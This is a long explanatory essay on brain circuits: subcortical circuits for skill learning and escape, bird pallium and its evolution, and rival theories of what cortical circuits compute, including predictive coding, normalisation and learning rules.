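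Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, found that a skill rats need motor cortex to learn is probably stored in the pathway from the thalamus to the striatum. The part of the striatum that controls movement gets signals from both motor cortex and the thalamus. Silencing the motor cortex cells that project there prevented rats from learning a lever-pressing skill, but made no difference once they had learned it. Silencing the thalamic cells that project there disrupted the learned skill. The rats went back to pressing the lever as untrained rats do, and could not relearn the skill.

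The untaught rats in Kawai's experiment may have lacked a way to assemble a new sequence of movements. Their problem was probably not with time itself, because rats with no neocortex in another experiment were still sensitive to time, though they did worse than normal rats on a task that depended on the spacing of their lever presses. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette, in *Creatures of habit* (2015), that lizards and other non-mammals move in extraordinary ways without a cortex like ours. He thinks mammals already had impressive movement circuits when the cortex evolved, but these suited particular situations, and the cortex made behaviour more flexible.

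The experiment supports this view for one kind of skill, since Kawai and colleagues deliberately chose a task that required no dexterity. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning*, a 2023 review, concludes that animals need motor cortex for dexterous movements as well as for learning. In people, a stroke in motor cortex can paralyse a hand that has had decades of practice.

### Circuits for hunger and escape

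A rat without a cortex still gets hungry, fights and flees because the circuits for these behaviours lie deeper in the brain. Merker reports that electrically stimulating the midbrain or the region just above it, which includes the hypothalamus, produces the most complete and natural-looking behaviour, such as exploring, eating or self-defence. Stimulation higher up or lower down tends to produce only fragments of behaviour.

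One group of cells in the hypothalamus becomes active when a mouse is short of energy, and switching these cells on with light can make a well-fed mouse start eating within minutes. The cells' response to an energy shortage and their effect on eating don't need to be learned.

Escape from a predator shows in more detail how an inherited circuit can make a decision. If a dark disc suddenly expands above a laboratory mouse, the mouse runs for shelter, even if it has never seen a bird of prey. The main structures are the superior colliculus, which Sur's group destroyed in their ferrets, and the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells at the centre of the midbrain. Dominic Evans, Tiago Branco and colleagues worked out much of the circuit in 2018:

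1. Signals from the eye reach the upper layers of the superior colliculus, which contain a map of the space around the animal.
2. Excitatory cells in its deeper layers become more active the more threatening the disc looks. A faint disc has less effect than a dark one.
3. These cells excite cells in the periaqueductal grey, but the connections are weak and often fail. A brief or feeble signal therefore goes no further.
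4. The cells in the colliculus also excite one another, so a strong signal grows and lasts. Their synapses onto the periaqueductal grey become temporarily stronger with repeated use.
5. Once enough signals get through, the cells in the periaqueductal grey fire and the mouse runs. The more active they are, the more vigorously it flees.

The weak connection works as a threshold. Without it, a mouse would flee from every passing shadow and have little time to eat. The circuit also relies on recurrent excitation to strengthen its input, as Douglas and Martin proposed for the neocortex. This circuit has one narrow job, so recurrent amplification in the cortex is poor evidence that the cortex is general-purpose.

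The neocortex does contribute to where a mouse runs. In 2023 Dario Campagner, Branco and colleagues blocked signals to the colliculus from retrosplenial cortex, an area that helps an animal keep track of direction. The mice still fled, but often not along the best route to shelter. A mouse has to learn where the shelter is in each new place, whereas the danger of something swooping from above has stayed the same for millions of years.

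These are the clearest specialised structures in the brain. They aren't completely fixed, since a mouse can learn to ignore a harmless shadow, but training would not turn the escape circuit into one for recognising voices. The cerebellum and basal ganglia, by contrast, can learn about almost any subject. Some theorists, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, divide the brain in roughly this way, into parts that learn and parts that steer the learning.

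Merker goes further and proposes that the upper brainstem has overall control, with the cortex as one of several systems competing to determine what the animal does next. This fits a rat's behaviour better than a person's. Even so, a mammal's neocortex never has to learn by trial and error that the animal should eat, breathe or run from a hawk.

### What crows and parrots can do

Rats without a cortex keep a broad set of inherited behaviours and can learn simple new ones. Neither requires much flexible problem solving, and birds are a better test of that. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts that anatomists in the early twentieth century saw no neocortex in birds and assumed most of their behaviour was reflex. Researchers then began to test birds, and an African grey parrot called Alex learned to count and name objects. Chickadees keep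 track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. In Sydney, wild cockatoos learned to open household bins, and the behaviour spread between suburbs as birds copied one another.

In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows short rods that could reach food only if a bird pushed two together. Four crows did this without training, and one later joined three or four pieces. The species makes tools in the wild, so skill with a stick might be an inherited speciality, but that seems less likely to explain how the crows joined the rods.

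Ravens don't normally use tools, but Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught them that a certain tool would release food from a box. Later, with the box out of sight, they offered each bird a tray holding the tool and several useless objects, then brought the box back 15 minutes afterwards. The ravens usually chose the tool and kept it, and they did just as well when the wait was 17 hours. They also learned to save a token they could exchange for food.

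It is less certain that the ravens were imagining the future. The tool had already earned them food, so they might simply have come to value it. In 2018 the biologist Johan Lind showed that a simulated learner with no ability to plan could reproduce the results. The pigeons learned to tell dozens of four-letter words from strings of letters that weren't words, which is less than the English spelling of a six-year-old that Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) credits them with. Still, neither bartering nor reading has any history in the evolution of these birds, so they must have some fairly general means of learning.

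The birds do all this with brains that are very small but densely packed with neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, dissolved the brains of 28 bird species and counted the neurons.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |

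A macaw therefore has slightly more of these neurons than a monkey whose brain is four times as heavy. But density can't be the whole explanation. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Estimates for the chimpanzee's cortex are around six billion neurons or more. Either birds need fewer neurons for the same abilities, or the tests on which they match chimpanzees miss much of what chimpanzees can do.

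### Fibres at right angles

A bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters of cells, without the six layers of the neocortex. Two parts of it receive sensory signals through the thalamus: the hyperpallium, or Wulst, at the top of the forebrain, and the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large bulge beneath it. In the 1960s Harvey Karten, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the DVR's connections and found that they resembled those of the neocortex.

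Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, looked for the resemblance across the whole pallium. They shone polarised light through thin sections of pigeon brain and mapped the direction of the nerve fibres at every point from the way the fibres altered the light. They also put tracers into the brains of pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related, to see which cells the fibres connected.

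In the sensory parts of the DVR and in the hyperpallium, most fibres ran in one of two directions. Some formed parallel bundles running both ways between the zone that received thalamic input and the areas stacked next to it, rather like a cortical column. Others ran at right angles to these, like fibres within a cortical layer, joining neighbouring columns and reaching distant areas. Stacho and colleagues found this pattern for vision, hearing and touch in both species, and called it a canonical circuit.

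They also found differences from the neocortex. The bird's input zones send fibres straight to the striatum and get extensive feedback from the areas they supply, whereas layer 4 gets relatively little feedback. The pattern was also missing from the DVR's motor and associative regions, where the fibres formed an irregular patchwork. This is more awkward for the comparison with neocortex, because one of these regions, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is the best candidate for flexible thought in the bird brain. It does much of what prefrontal cortex does in mammals, and in crows it contains neurons that respond to the number of items in a picture or to the rule the bird is currently following.

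Stacho and colleagues argue that similar circuits probably use similar computational strategies and so produce similar mental abilities. Like Mountcastle, they infer computation from structure, and here the inference works best for the senses. They did not study crows or parrots, but the owls and pigeons they did study are distantly related enough to suggest that most birds share the pattern.

### Inherited or evolved twice

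Birds and mammals last shared a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. Karten thought that both groups had inherited their circuits from it, because the adult wiring is so similar. Luis Puelles, an anatomist in Spain, compared embryos and concluded the opposite. The neocortex grows from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium, while the DVR grows from the ventral part, which in mammals mostly produces the olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 combined evidence from adult wiring and embryonic development.

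Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied when each circuit's neurons form. They injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which later showed which neurons had formed around that time. In all three animals, the circuit has neurons that receive input from the thalamus, neurons that combine signals, and neurons that send output elsewhere.

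| Circuit | Order in which its neurons form |
|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Deep output layers first, then the input layer, with the combining neurons of layers 2 and 3 last |
| Chick DVR | Input neurons first |
| Chick hyperpallium | An order unlike either of these |
| Gecko, upper circuit | As in the mouse neocortex |
| Gecko, lower circuit | As in the chick DVR |

The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately and arrived at similar results. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt because birds and bats both inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings independently. Birds and mammals likewise both inherited a pallium, however it later evolved in each group.

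In the second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024, first released as a preprint), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared the cells themselves. They recorded which genes were active in nearly 92,000 cells from adult chickens and compared the results with data from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory cell types had a clear match in the mouse, as did many excitatory cells in the hippocampus. Excitatory cells elsewhere had diverged. For example, the gene activity of the DVR's input neurons was closest to that of cells in the mouse's olfactory cortex, although anatomists had likened these neurons to layer 4.

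Some neurons in the mesopallium, the upper part of the DVR, were an exception and resembled cells in the deep layers of the neocortex. Niklas Kempynck, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found the same match in the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, by training neural networks on the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. But the matched cells may not play the same role, since several of the mouse cells that Zaremba and colleagues matched to the mesopallium send their output to the thalamus, while most mesopallial neurons connect only within the forebrain.

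Zaremba and colleagues also found that adult cells that resemble each other don't necessarily share an ancestry. Many neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, the largest part of its DVR, had almost the same active genes, although they came from different parts of the embryo. If cells can converge like this within one brain, similar cells in birds and mammals could also have converged.

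Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. In Quanta Magazine, one specialist sided with Puelles, Güntürkün leaned towards Karten, and Fernando García-Moreno, a senior researcher on two of the papers, said both were right. Part of the dispute is about what counts as inheritance. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit must still develop as it did in the ancestor. Someone who thinks evolution can keep a circuit while changing how embryos build it won't accept their conclusion. On balance the evidence favours separate origins, because the circuits develop in different places and at different times, and most of their excitatory cells differ.

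If Karten was right after all, crows have an old version of the cortical circuit, so they are not an example of intelligence without it. The circuit could still be necessary for intelligence, though not its arrangement in six layers. It would not be sufficient, because lizards and turtles would have inherited it too and have shown nothing like a crow's range of skills. The crow's advantage would have to come from something else, such as its number of neurons.

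If the circuits evolved twice, general intelligence doesn't require the mammalian circuit, with its particular excitatory cells and way of developing. It might still require similar wiring. Separate evolution would give this looser claim some support, because two lineages that arrived independently at similar wiring may have found one of the few arrangements that work. The evidence is weaker because both lineages started with a pallium, much the same inhibitory cells and a thalamus that relayed sensory information. Octopuses suggest that very different arrangements can also support some flexible behaviour, since they solve puzzles and unscrew jars with brains that evolved independently of vertebrate brains.

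The nidopallium caudolaterale is a problem even for the looser claim, because crows seem to make many of their decisions there and it lacks the regular grid of fibres. The same connections might exist there in a less regular arrangement, just as rat V1 detects the angles of lines without orientation columns. Polarised light can't settle this, because it shows the direction of fibres but not which cells they connect.

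## Predictive coding and rival accounts of what the circuit computes, from 1999

Even a complete list of the connections in a brain would not be enough to work out what its circuits compute, because the same wiring can compute different things depending on how much excitation a neuron needs to fire. Suppose a neuron receives one unit of excitation from cell A and one from cell B. If it needs two units to fire, it fires only when both cells are active, so it computes "A and B". If it needs one, it fires when either is active, so it computes "A or B".

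The same problem arises in larger circuits. In *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding*, Lee, Pennartz and Mejias (2025) simulated two small circuits of excitatory, Pvalb, Sst and VIP cells with the same internal connections. One circuit responded when its input was stronger than expected, and the other when it was weaker. The circuits differed only in which cells the incoming fibres contacted, a difference that a diagram of the local circuit would not show.

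Anatomy can therefore rule out some theories of the circuit, but it can't distinguish between theories that need the same wiring. The most tested theory is predictive coding, which holds that the cortex constantly predicts its own input and passes on mainly what it failed to predict.

### A network that predicts its input

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard used this idea to explain endstopping, in which many V1 cells respond strongly to a short line but weakly, or not at all, when the same line extends beyond their receptive field. This is puzzling if the cells detect lines, because the longer line still crosses the receptive field.

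Rao and Ballard built a network with an image at the bottom and two levels of model neurons above it. Each level of neurons predicted the activity of the level below. The network subtracted this prediction from the actual activity and sent the difference, the prediction error, back up to correct the estimate that had produced the prediction. After training on several thousand patches of natural images, the first-level neurons responded to edges at particular angles, as V1 cells do.

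Many of the cells that carried errors were also endstopped. In natural scenes a short line is usually part of a longer one, so the network had learned to predict that lines would continue. A long line matched this prediction, so it left much less error than a short one. Of 32 error cells in the middle of the network, 28 were endstopped. When Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback from the higher level, only five remained endstopped.

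They also pointed out that their equation could be rearranged so that inhibition between neighbouring cells in the same area replaced some of the feedback. Endstopping in a real V1 cell therefore does not prove that a higher area is sending it predictions.

### Combining a prediction with an observation

With a single quantity to estimate, the network's update equation reduces to:

change in μ = k × [Πₒ(x − μ) − Πₚ(μ − m)]

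Here μ is the current estimate, x is the observation from below, and m is the prior, the value that the level above predicts. Πₒ and Πₚ are the precisions of the observation and the prior. Precision measures reliability and is 1 divided by the variance. The small number k sets how fast the estimate changes. Each bracketed difference is a prediction error, and the two errors move the estimate toward x and m respectively.

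Suppose the prior is 3, the observation is 5, and k is 0.1.

| Step | Estimate, both equally reliable | Estimate, observation four times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.49 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 4.5 |
| Settled | 4 | 4.6 |

The estimate stops moving when the two pulls are equal. At 4.6 the observation is 0.4 away with a weight of 4, and the prior is 1.6 away with a weight of 1, so each pulls with a strength of 1.6. Setting the change to zero gives the general answer:

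μ = (Πₒx + Πₚm) / (Πₒ + Πₚ)

This is the average of the two values, weighted by precision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same result when the uncertainty in both values follows a bell curve. Many theorists therefore describe predictive coding as a way for neurons to carry out Bayesian inference. Some also treat attention as an increase in the precision that the cortex assigns to certain errors.

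The same errors drive learning, but more slowly. In Rao and Ballard's network, a connection that carries a prediction changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity of the cell making the prediction. If an active cell keeps predicting too little, its connection strengthens until the error disappears.

### Assigning the terms to layers

The 1999 model had separate cells for estimates and errors but specified only roughly where in the cortex they might be. In *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding* (2012), Bastos, Usrey and colleagues tried to match each term of a fuller equation to a cell population in the canonical microcircuit.

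Bastos and colleagues argued mainly from the connections between areas. Fibres that run forward, from V1 to V2 for example, start mostly in the superficial layers, while fibres that run back start mostly in the deep layers. If errors travel forward and predictions travel back, superficial pyramidal cells must send the errors and deep pyramidal cells the predictions. They assigned the errors arriving from the area below to excitatory cells in layer 4, and the current estimates to local cells in the superficial layers. Measurements from the visual cortex of cats and rats showed all but two of the connections this scheme required. The two missing connections were both onto inhibitory cells in layer 4.

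The scheme predicts that superficial cells should have faster rhythms than deep ones. The deep cells' estimates add up errors over time, which smooths out rapid changes. Errors of +1, −1, +1, −1 leave a running total that never exceeds 1, while five errors of +1 bring it to 5. Researchers had already found more gamma activity (roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second) in superficial layers and more of the slower alpha and beta rhythms in deep ones, so the scheme mainly explained a known result.

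The theory also requires feedback to cancel expected input, but most long-range fibres between cortical areas are excitatory. Bastos and colleagues suggested that these fibres excite inhibitory cells in layer 1, which then inhibit the pyramidal cells below. They cited an experiment in which researchers cooled monkeys' MT, the visual motion area, to silence its feedback. Cells in V1, V2 and V3 then responded less to a stimulus inside their receptive field, but on average more to one that extended beyond it. An extended stimulus is easier to predict from its surroundings, so losing the prediction should leave a larger error.

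This work showed that predictive coding could fit the anatomy, but not that the cortex uses it. Bastos and colleagues acknowledged that there were many ways to assign the terms to cells. For instance, their main scheme left out some feedback between neighbouring areas that starts in superficial layers.

### Surprise without repetition

Many early tests played a repeated sound and then a different one. The different sound produces a larger response, as expected under predictive coding, but adaptation is a simpler explanation. Neurons respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, and a new stimulus activates cells that have not adapted.

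To distinguish adaptation from predictive coding, researchers repeat a sequence such as AAAB until the final B is expected. The B is still a local oddball, because it differs from the sounds just before it, but it is no longer surprising. If the sequence then ends in A instead, that last A is a global oddball, because it repeats the previous sound but breaks the learned pattern. Adaptation predicts a weak response to it, while predictive coding predicts a strong one.

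Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, reviewed the results in monkeys and people. Bastos, who led the 2012 paper, had by then come to think the classic theory was wrong. Brain scans and recordings of summed electrical activity had shown responses to global oddballs in many areas, including early sensory ones, but recordings from individual neurons mostly had not. In macaques, local oddballs drove neurons in an auditory area, but global oddballs had no detectable effect there. In the frontal eye fields, part of prefrontal cortex, a computer program could detect global oddballs from the neurons' firing while the monkey was awake, but not under the anaesthetic propofol. Even in the awake monkey, only about 9 percent of individual neurons there responded significantly.

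Westerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, found much the same in the visual systems of mice and monkeys passively watching images. Only higher areas responded to global oddballs. More than half of all neurons responded most to local oddballs that the animals had seen often enough to predict, so prediction had done little to suppress these responses. Manipulating interneurons with light revealed no sign that they subtract predictions. The error signals that did appear were distributed across cortical layers in the pattern expected of feedback, whereas in the 2012 scheme errors travel forward.

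Gabhart and colleagues propose an alternative they call predictive routing. Slow rhythms from the deep layers suppress in advance the cells that would respond to an expected stimulus. A surprising stimulus activates cells that have not been suppressed, so it gets a larger response without any cell having to calculate an error.

But global oddballs may be a poor test, according to a mouse study by Peterka, Imai and colleagues (2026), *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*. When the mice had seen the image sequence AAAAB fewer than ten times, their V1 already responded to the final B no more than it would in a random sequence. When the sequence ended unexpectedly in a new image, C, V1 responded strongly, and this extra response depended on feedback from the anterior cingulate area, near the front of the brain. When the sequence ended unexpectedly in another A, however, V1 responded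 weakly, apparently because adaptation to A hid the surprise.

Adaptation could explain why the macaque auditory neurons didn't signal a surprising repetition. It doesn't explain another result in Gabhart and colleagues' review, in which V1 and V4 neurons responded equally to an image whether it appeared at its usual place in a sequence, earlier, or later. The mouse and monkey results may differ because of the species, or because Peterka's team measured calcium and summed electrical activity instead of individual spikes.

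### What V1 finds surprising

Other experiments support the layer assignment. In *The representation of omitted sounds in the mouse auditory cortex*, the response to a missing sound was strongest near the surface and fell with depth. A response to silence can't come from unadapted cells reacting to a new sound, so this is good evidence of prediction. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* describes high-resolution scans of people's V1 in which the angle of an expected pattern was detectable in every layer, but the angle of an unexpected pattern was detectable only in the superficial layers.

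*Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* also reports that effects of predictability were strongest in superficial V1. The neurons responded most to simple features such as edges, but were most sensitive to whether more complex features were predictable. In the classic theory, however, as modeled in Rao and Ballard's network, an error cell in V1 signals a mismatch in the same simple features that V1 represents. *Feature-specific predictive processing* (Richter, Uran and colleagues, 2025) cites other evidence that errors in early sensory areas may reflect high-level surprise. *Spatial predictive coding in visual cortical neurons* (Zhang, Grødem and colleagues, 2025) reports that mouse visual cortex responded to a mismatch because an image was new, not because it came at an unexpected time. Some results that researchers had taken as evidence of prediction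 over time may therefore have been responses to novelty.

In the most direct test of the circuit, *A functional influence based circuit motif*, Vasilevskaya and Keller measured how cells in different layers of mouse cortex influence one another. They identified likely error cells in layer 2/3 and likely estimate cells in layer 5. In the hierarchical version of predictive coding, layer 5 passes unexplained input to the error cells, while in the non-hierarchical version it sends them predictions. The effect of layer 2/3 on layer 5 did not fit the hierarchical version, and the effect of layer 5 on layer 2/3 did not fit the non-hierarchical version. The journal eLife's assessment called the evidence convincing.

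The cortical hierarchy is weak in mice. One estimate cited by Granier and colleagues puts it at 19 percent, on a scale where 0 percent means that connections run forward and back at random and 100 percent means a perfect hierarchy. This is a difficulty for any theory in which every error goes to a higher area, because such a theory depends on a clear ordering of areas.

Cortex could also predict well without cells that specialise in errors. Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, trained a recurrent network to predict films of natural scenes 40 milliseconds ahead. Its cells developed many of the wiring patterns of mouse V1. For example, cells tuned to similar angles were more likely to connect. The network scored 0.68 for resemblance to V1 wiring, where 1 is a perfect match. Networks of the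 same design trained to remove noise, fill in gaps or compress the picture scored 0.49, 0.48 and 0.25 respectively. Only about 6 percent of the predictive network's cells responded selectively to a surprising stimulus.

The evidence that expectations affect sensory cortex is now strong, at least in mice. The evidence for the 2012 circuit is much weaker. Nearly all of it comes from sensory and prefrontal areas, so it provides little information about whether motor cortex works the same way.

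### Dividing by the neighbours

In 2012 Matteo Carandini and David Heeger proposed a simpler canonical computation, divisive normalisation. Each neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the total input to a pool of neurons around it:

response = R × D / (σ + sum of D across the pool)

D is the input that drives a neuron, R sets the maximum response, and σ is a constant that keeps the response small when all the inputs are tiny. The full version also raises the inputs to a power.

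Suppose a V1 cell has R = 100 and σ = 10, and a line at its preferred angle gives it an input of 30. If no other cell in the pool is active, it responds at 100 × 30 / 40 = 75. A second line at right angles to the first does not drive this cell but adds 60 to the pool, so the response falls to 100 × 30 / 100 = 30. Real V1 cells show this kind of suppression.

Normalisation also stops bright scenes from overloading the cells. If two cells receive inputs of 30 and 10 and a higher contrast doubles both, their responses stay in the ratio of 3 to 1, because both cells divide by the same total. The pattern across the cells therefore identifies the angle of the line at any contrast.

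Carandini and Heeger found the same normalisation equation useful for describing the retina, V1, MT, the effects of attention, and the way neurons represent the value of a choice. It also describes the olfactory system of fruit flies. This range of evidence makes normalisation a good candidate for a computation that many cortical areas share. Flies have no neocortex, however, so normalisation is a poor explanation of what is special about it.

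The mechanism also differs. In flies, inhibitory cells reduce the release of transmitter from incoming fibres. The mechanism in V1 was still uncertain, and Carandini and Heeger doubted that a single one would explain every case. Nathan Wilson, Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported in 2012 that in mouse V1, Pvalb cells divide the responses of pyramidal cells and Sst cells subtract from them, but another group's results that year suggested different roles for the two cell types. So different circuits can perform the same computation, and a single circuit can perform more than one.

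Normalisation and predictive coding can both be correct. Rao and Ballard suggested that repeatedly subtracting the activity of neighbouring cells could have much the same effect as the division in normalisation. Normalisation covers less, because it describes how a response is scaled but not what the cortex represents or how it learns.

### Neurons that wait for the next input

Jeff Hawkins and colleagues at his company, Numenta, began with the single neuron. Most synapses on a pyramidal cell are far from the cell body, and one of them alone has little effect there. But when several on the same stretch of dendrite are active together, that stretch can produce an electrical spike, which brings the cell closer to firing without making it fire. Bennett (2020) explains in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* that a cell in the Numenta model can be inactive, active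 or predictive, and that a predictive cell is one that a dendritic spike has primed.

A network learning the sequences ABCD and XBCY must still have the first letter stored when it reaches C, because that letter determines whether D or Y comes next.

1. Several cells in one minicolumn all respond to B. Another minicolumn does the same for C.
2. After A, dendritic spikes prime one of the B cells. After X, they prime a different one.
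3. When B arrives, the primed cell fires slightly before its neighbours, and local inhibition keeps them silent.
4. That B cell primes its own C cell, so the C in ABCD activates a different cell from the C in XBCY. One of these primes D and the other primes Y.
5. If an input comes that no cell was primed for, the whole minicolumn fires, which marks the surprise.

The network learns by a Hebbian rule that strengthens the distant synapses active just before a cell fires. Bennett considers this rule more realistic than the learning methods in rival models, but points out that the Numenta models could not link items separated by pauses of several seconds, and could not explain attention or how columns coordinate their timing.

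Physiologists have good evidence of dendritic spikes in pyramidal cells, but much less evidence that cortical cells use them to store sequences in this way. The model also relies on minicolumns, and tracing in cat V1 has cast doubt on whether they are a real unit.

From 2017 Hawkins and colleagues added reference frames to their theory. They proposed that every cortical column combines its sensory input with the location of that input on the object, and so learns models of whole objects. For example, a fingertip that feels a curved edge could be touching a cup, a bowl or a lamp, but if the cortex also tracks where the finger is on the object, a few more touches will rule out the alternatives. Columns that receive different inputs would then combine their evidence to identify the object, which the group calls voting. The location signal would come from cells like the grid cells of the entorhinal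 cortex, which the group expects to find throughout the neocortex.

Researchers have found some hints of such cells. Brain scans have shown grid-like signals in people's frontal cortex, and in 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported grid-like firing in the somatosensory cortex of rats. But the cells in rats tracked the animal's position in a box, whereas the theory requires cells in every column that track the position of a paw or whisker on an object.

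In 2025 Hawkins, Niels Leadholm and Viviane Clay extended the theory to the connections between areas. They proposed that even V1 can learn complete objects, and that connections to higher areas serve to combine objects, such as a cup and the logo printed on it. Their colleagues also tested Monty, a computer program built from modules that resemble these columns. It could recognise household objects and their orientation from a moving sensor, and could learn new objects quickly without forgetting old ones. This supports the idea as engineering, but does not show that the cortex works the same way.

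### Choosing the best explanation

Dileep George, who founded Numenta with Hawkins and others, later developed the recursive cortical network, a vision program that became known in 2017 for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text tests that websites use to block bots. In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025) asked how the cortex would have to be wired to run this program. Bastos and colleagues had started with a general equation, but George's team started with a working program because they thought that only one able to handle real images would reveal which details of the circuit matter.

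The network treats each feature as either present or absent. Suppose an image has three dark pixels in a row, and the network has three features: a long bar covering all three pixels, a short bar covering the left two, and a short bar covering the right two. On the first upward pass, the pixels support all three features. Each feature then sends a message back down indicating which pixels it accounts for. The next upward messages assign more of the evidence to the more likely features, and after a few rounds the network settles on the long bar.

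The long bar is a more probable explanation than the two short bars because it accounts for the whole input with one feature instead of two. If each feature independently has a 10 percent chance of being present, the chance of the long bar alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 percent, while the chance of the two short bars without the long one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 percent. Researchers call this competition between explanations "explaining away".

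Predictive coding in its usual form handles choices between distinct alternatives badly. If an object must be at either position 3 or position 5, it can settle on the average, 4, which is certainly wrong. A network of yes-or-no features can settle on one of the two positions. However, its messages travel in loops, and it is not guaranteed to reach the best answer, although in practice it often does.

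In George and colleagues' theory, a cortical column represents one feature, such as a line at a particular angle. Some of its layers compare the feature with its neighbours, some with the larger shapes it might belong to, and others with the smaller parts that make it up. The theory also assigns a function to the indirect route between cortical areas through the thalamus. In simulations, the model reproduced the illusory edges that people see between separate corner shapes and the apparent spread of colour from thin lines into blank space.

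Experimenters can check these specific results against the activity and timing of real cells. The results don't yet show that the model fits better than its rivals, because George's team used what was already known about visual cortex to work out the circuit. Some parts of the model are also specific to vision. It handles outlines and surfaces separately and assigns them to different patches of primate V1, and it isn't clear what would correspond to these in auditory or motor cortex.

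### How the synapses might learn

The best-measured learning rule in the cortex depends on timing. In 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. A synapse strengthened when the sending cell fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakened when it fired 10 milliseconds after. This looks like a rule for learning causes, since it strengthens inputs that help make a cell fire.

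But the rule varies even within one cell. In 2006 two groups found that in layer 5 pyramidal cells, pairings that strengthened synapses near the cell body could weaken synapses far out on the dendrite. Dopamine and other chemicals also affect the result. One simple rule is therefore unlikely to apply everywhere in the cortex unless it accounts for a synapse's position and chemical surroundings.

Another limit of timing rules is that they use only information from the synapse and the two cells it joins. For a synapse early in a long chain, that information isn't enough to determine whether a change would improve the animal's behaviour. Artificial neural networks solve this problem with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the final error.

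A chain of two connections is enough to show the difficulty. An input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 2 to a middle cell, which passes its activity through a connection of strength −3 to the output. The output is 1 × 2 × −3 = −6, and it should have been −3. The error is therefore +3, and the output needs to rise. Backpropagation changes the early connection in proportion to the error, the later connection and the input:

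3 × −3 × 1 = −9

The early connection must weaken. If the later connection had been +3 and the error the same, the early one would have had to strengthen instead. So the correct change to the early synapse depends on the strength of a synapse on a different cell, further along.

Neurons have no obvious way to get this information. Signals travel along an axon in one direction, so the information would have to return through other fibres whose strengths matched those of the forward fibres. These return fibres would have to carry negative as well as positive errors, although a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. The errors would also have to reach each cell without disturbing the activity they were meant to correct.

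Forward and backward connections may not have to match exactly. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn when errors return through fixed, random connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust to suit the backward ones. In later tests, this worked much less well on hard image tasks. Predictive coding is another approach. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (Das, Ray and Bhattacharya, 2026) cites a proof that predictive coding networks can approximate backpropagation, and in some conditions match it exactly, while every connection uses only local signals.

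Dendrites may be able to carry the errors instead. In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues distinguish theories with dedicated error cells from theories in which each pyramidal cell receives or calculates an error in part of its dendrite. Input from below arrives mainly near the cell body, while much of the feedback from higher areas arrives on the distant branches near the surface of the cortex. In a 2018 model by João Sacramento, Walter Senn and colleagues, inhibitory cells learn to cancel the usual feedback on those branches. If the feedback is normally 10 and the inhibition removes 10, the synapses don't change. If a mistake raises the feedback to 12, the remaining 2 acts as an error and changes the synapses near the cell body. Another group proposed that a cell signals such errors by firing in rapid bursts, so that its single spikes can still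 carry the ordinary signal.

If errors stay mostly in the dendrites, electrodes that record spikes could miss them, which might explain some of the negative results on global oddballs. Some direct support for this idea comes from a 2023 study by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues, in which mice learned to control a device with the activity of a few cortical neurons. Some of the neurons helped when they fired more and others when they fired less, and the signals in their dendrites differed accordingly. A single reward signal sent to every cell would not produce this difference. The experiment doesn't show that the cortex can pass such corrections back through many stages, which is what makes backpropagation powerful.

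### One algorithm or a toolkit

All these proposals look for a computation that many areas share. In 2014 the psychologist Gary Marcus, with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, argued in *Science* that this search might be misguided. Decades of work had produced no agreement on what the canonical circuit does, and they doubted that one operation could account for tasks as different as recognising a face and producing a sentence.

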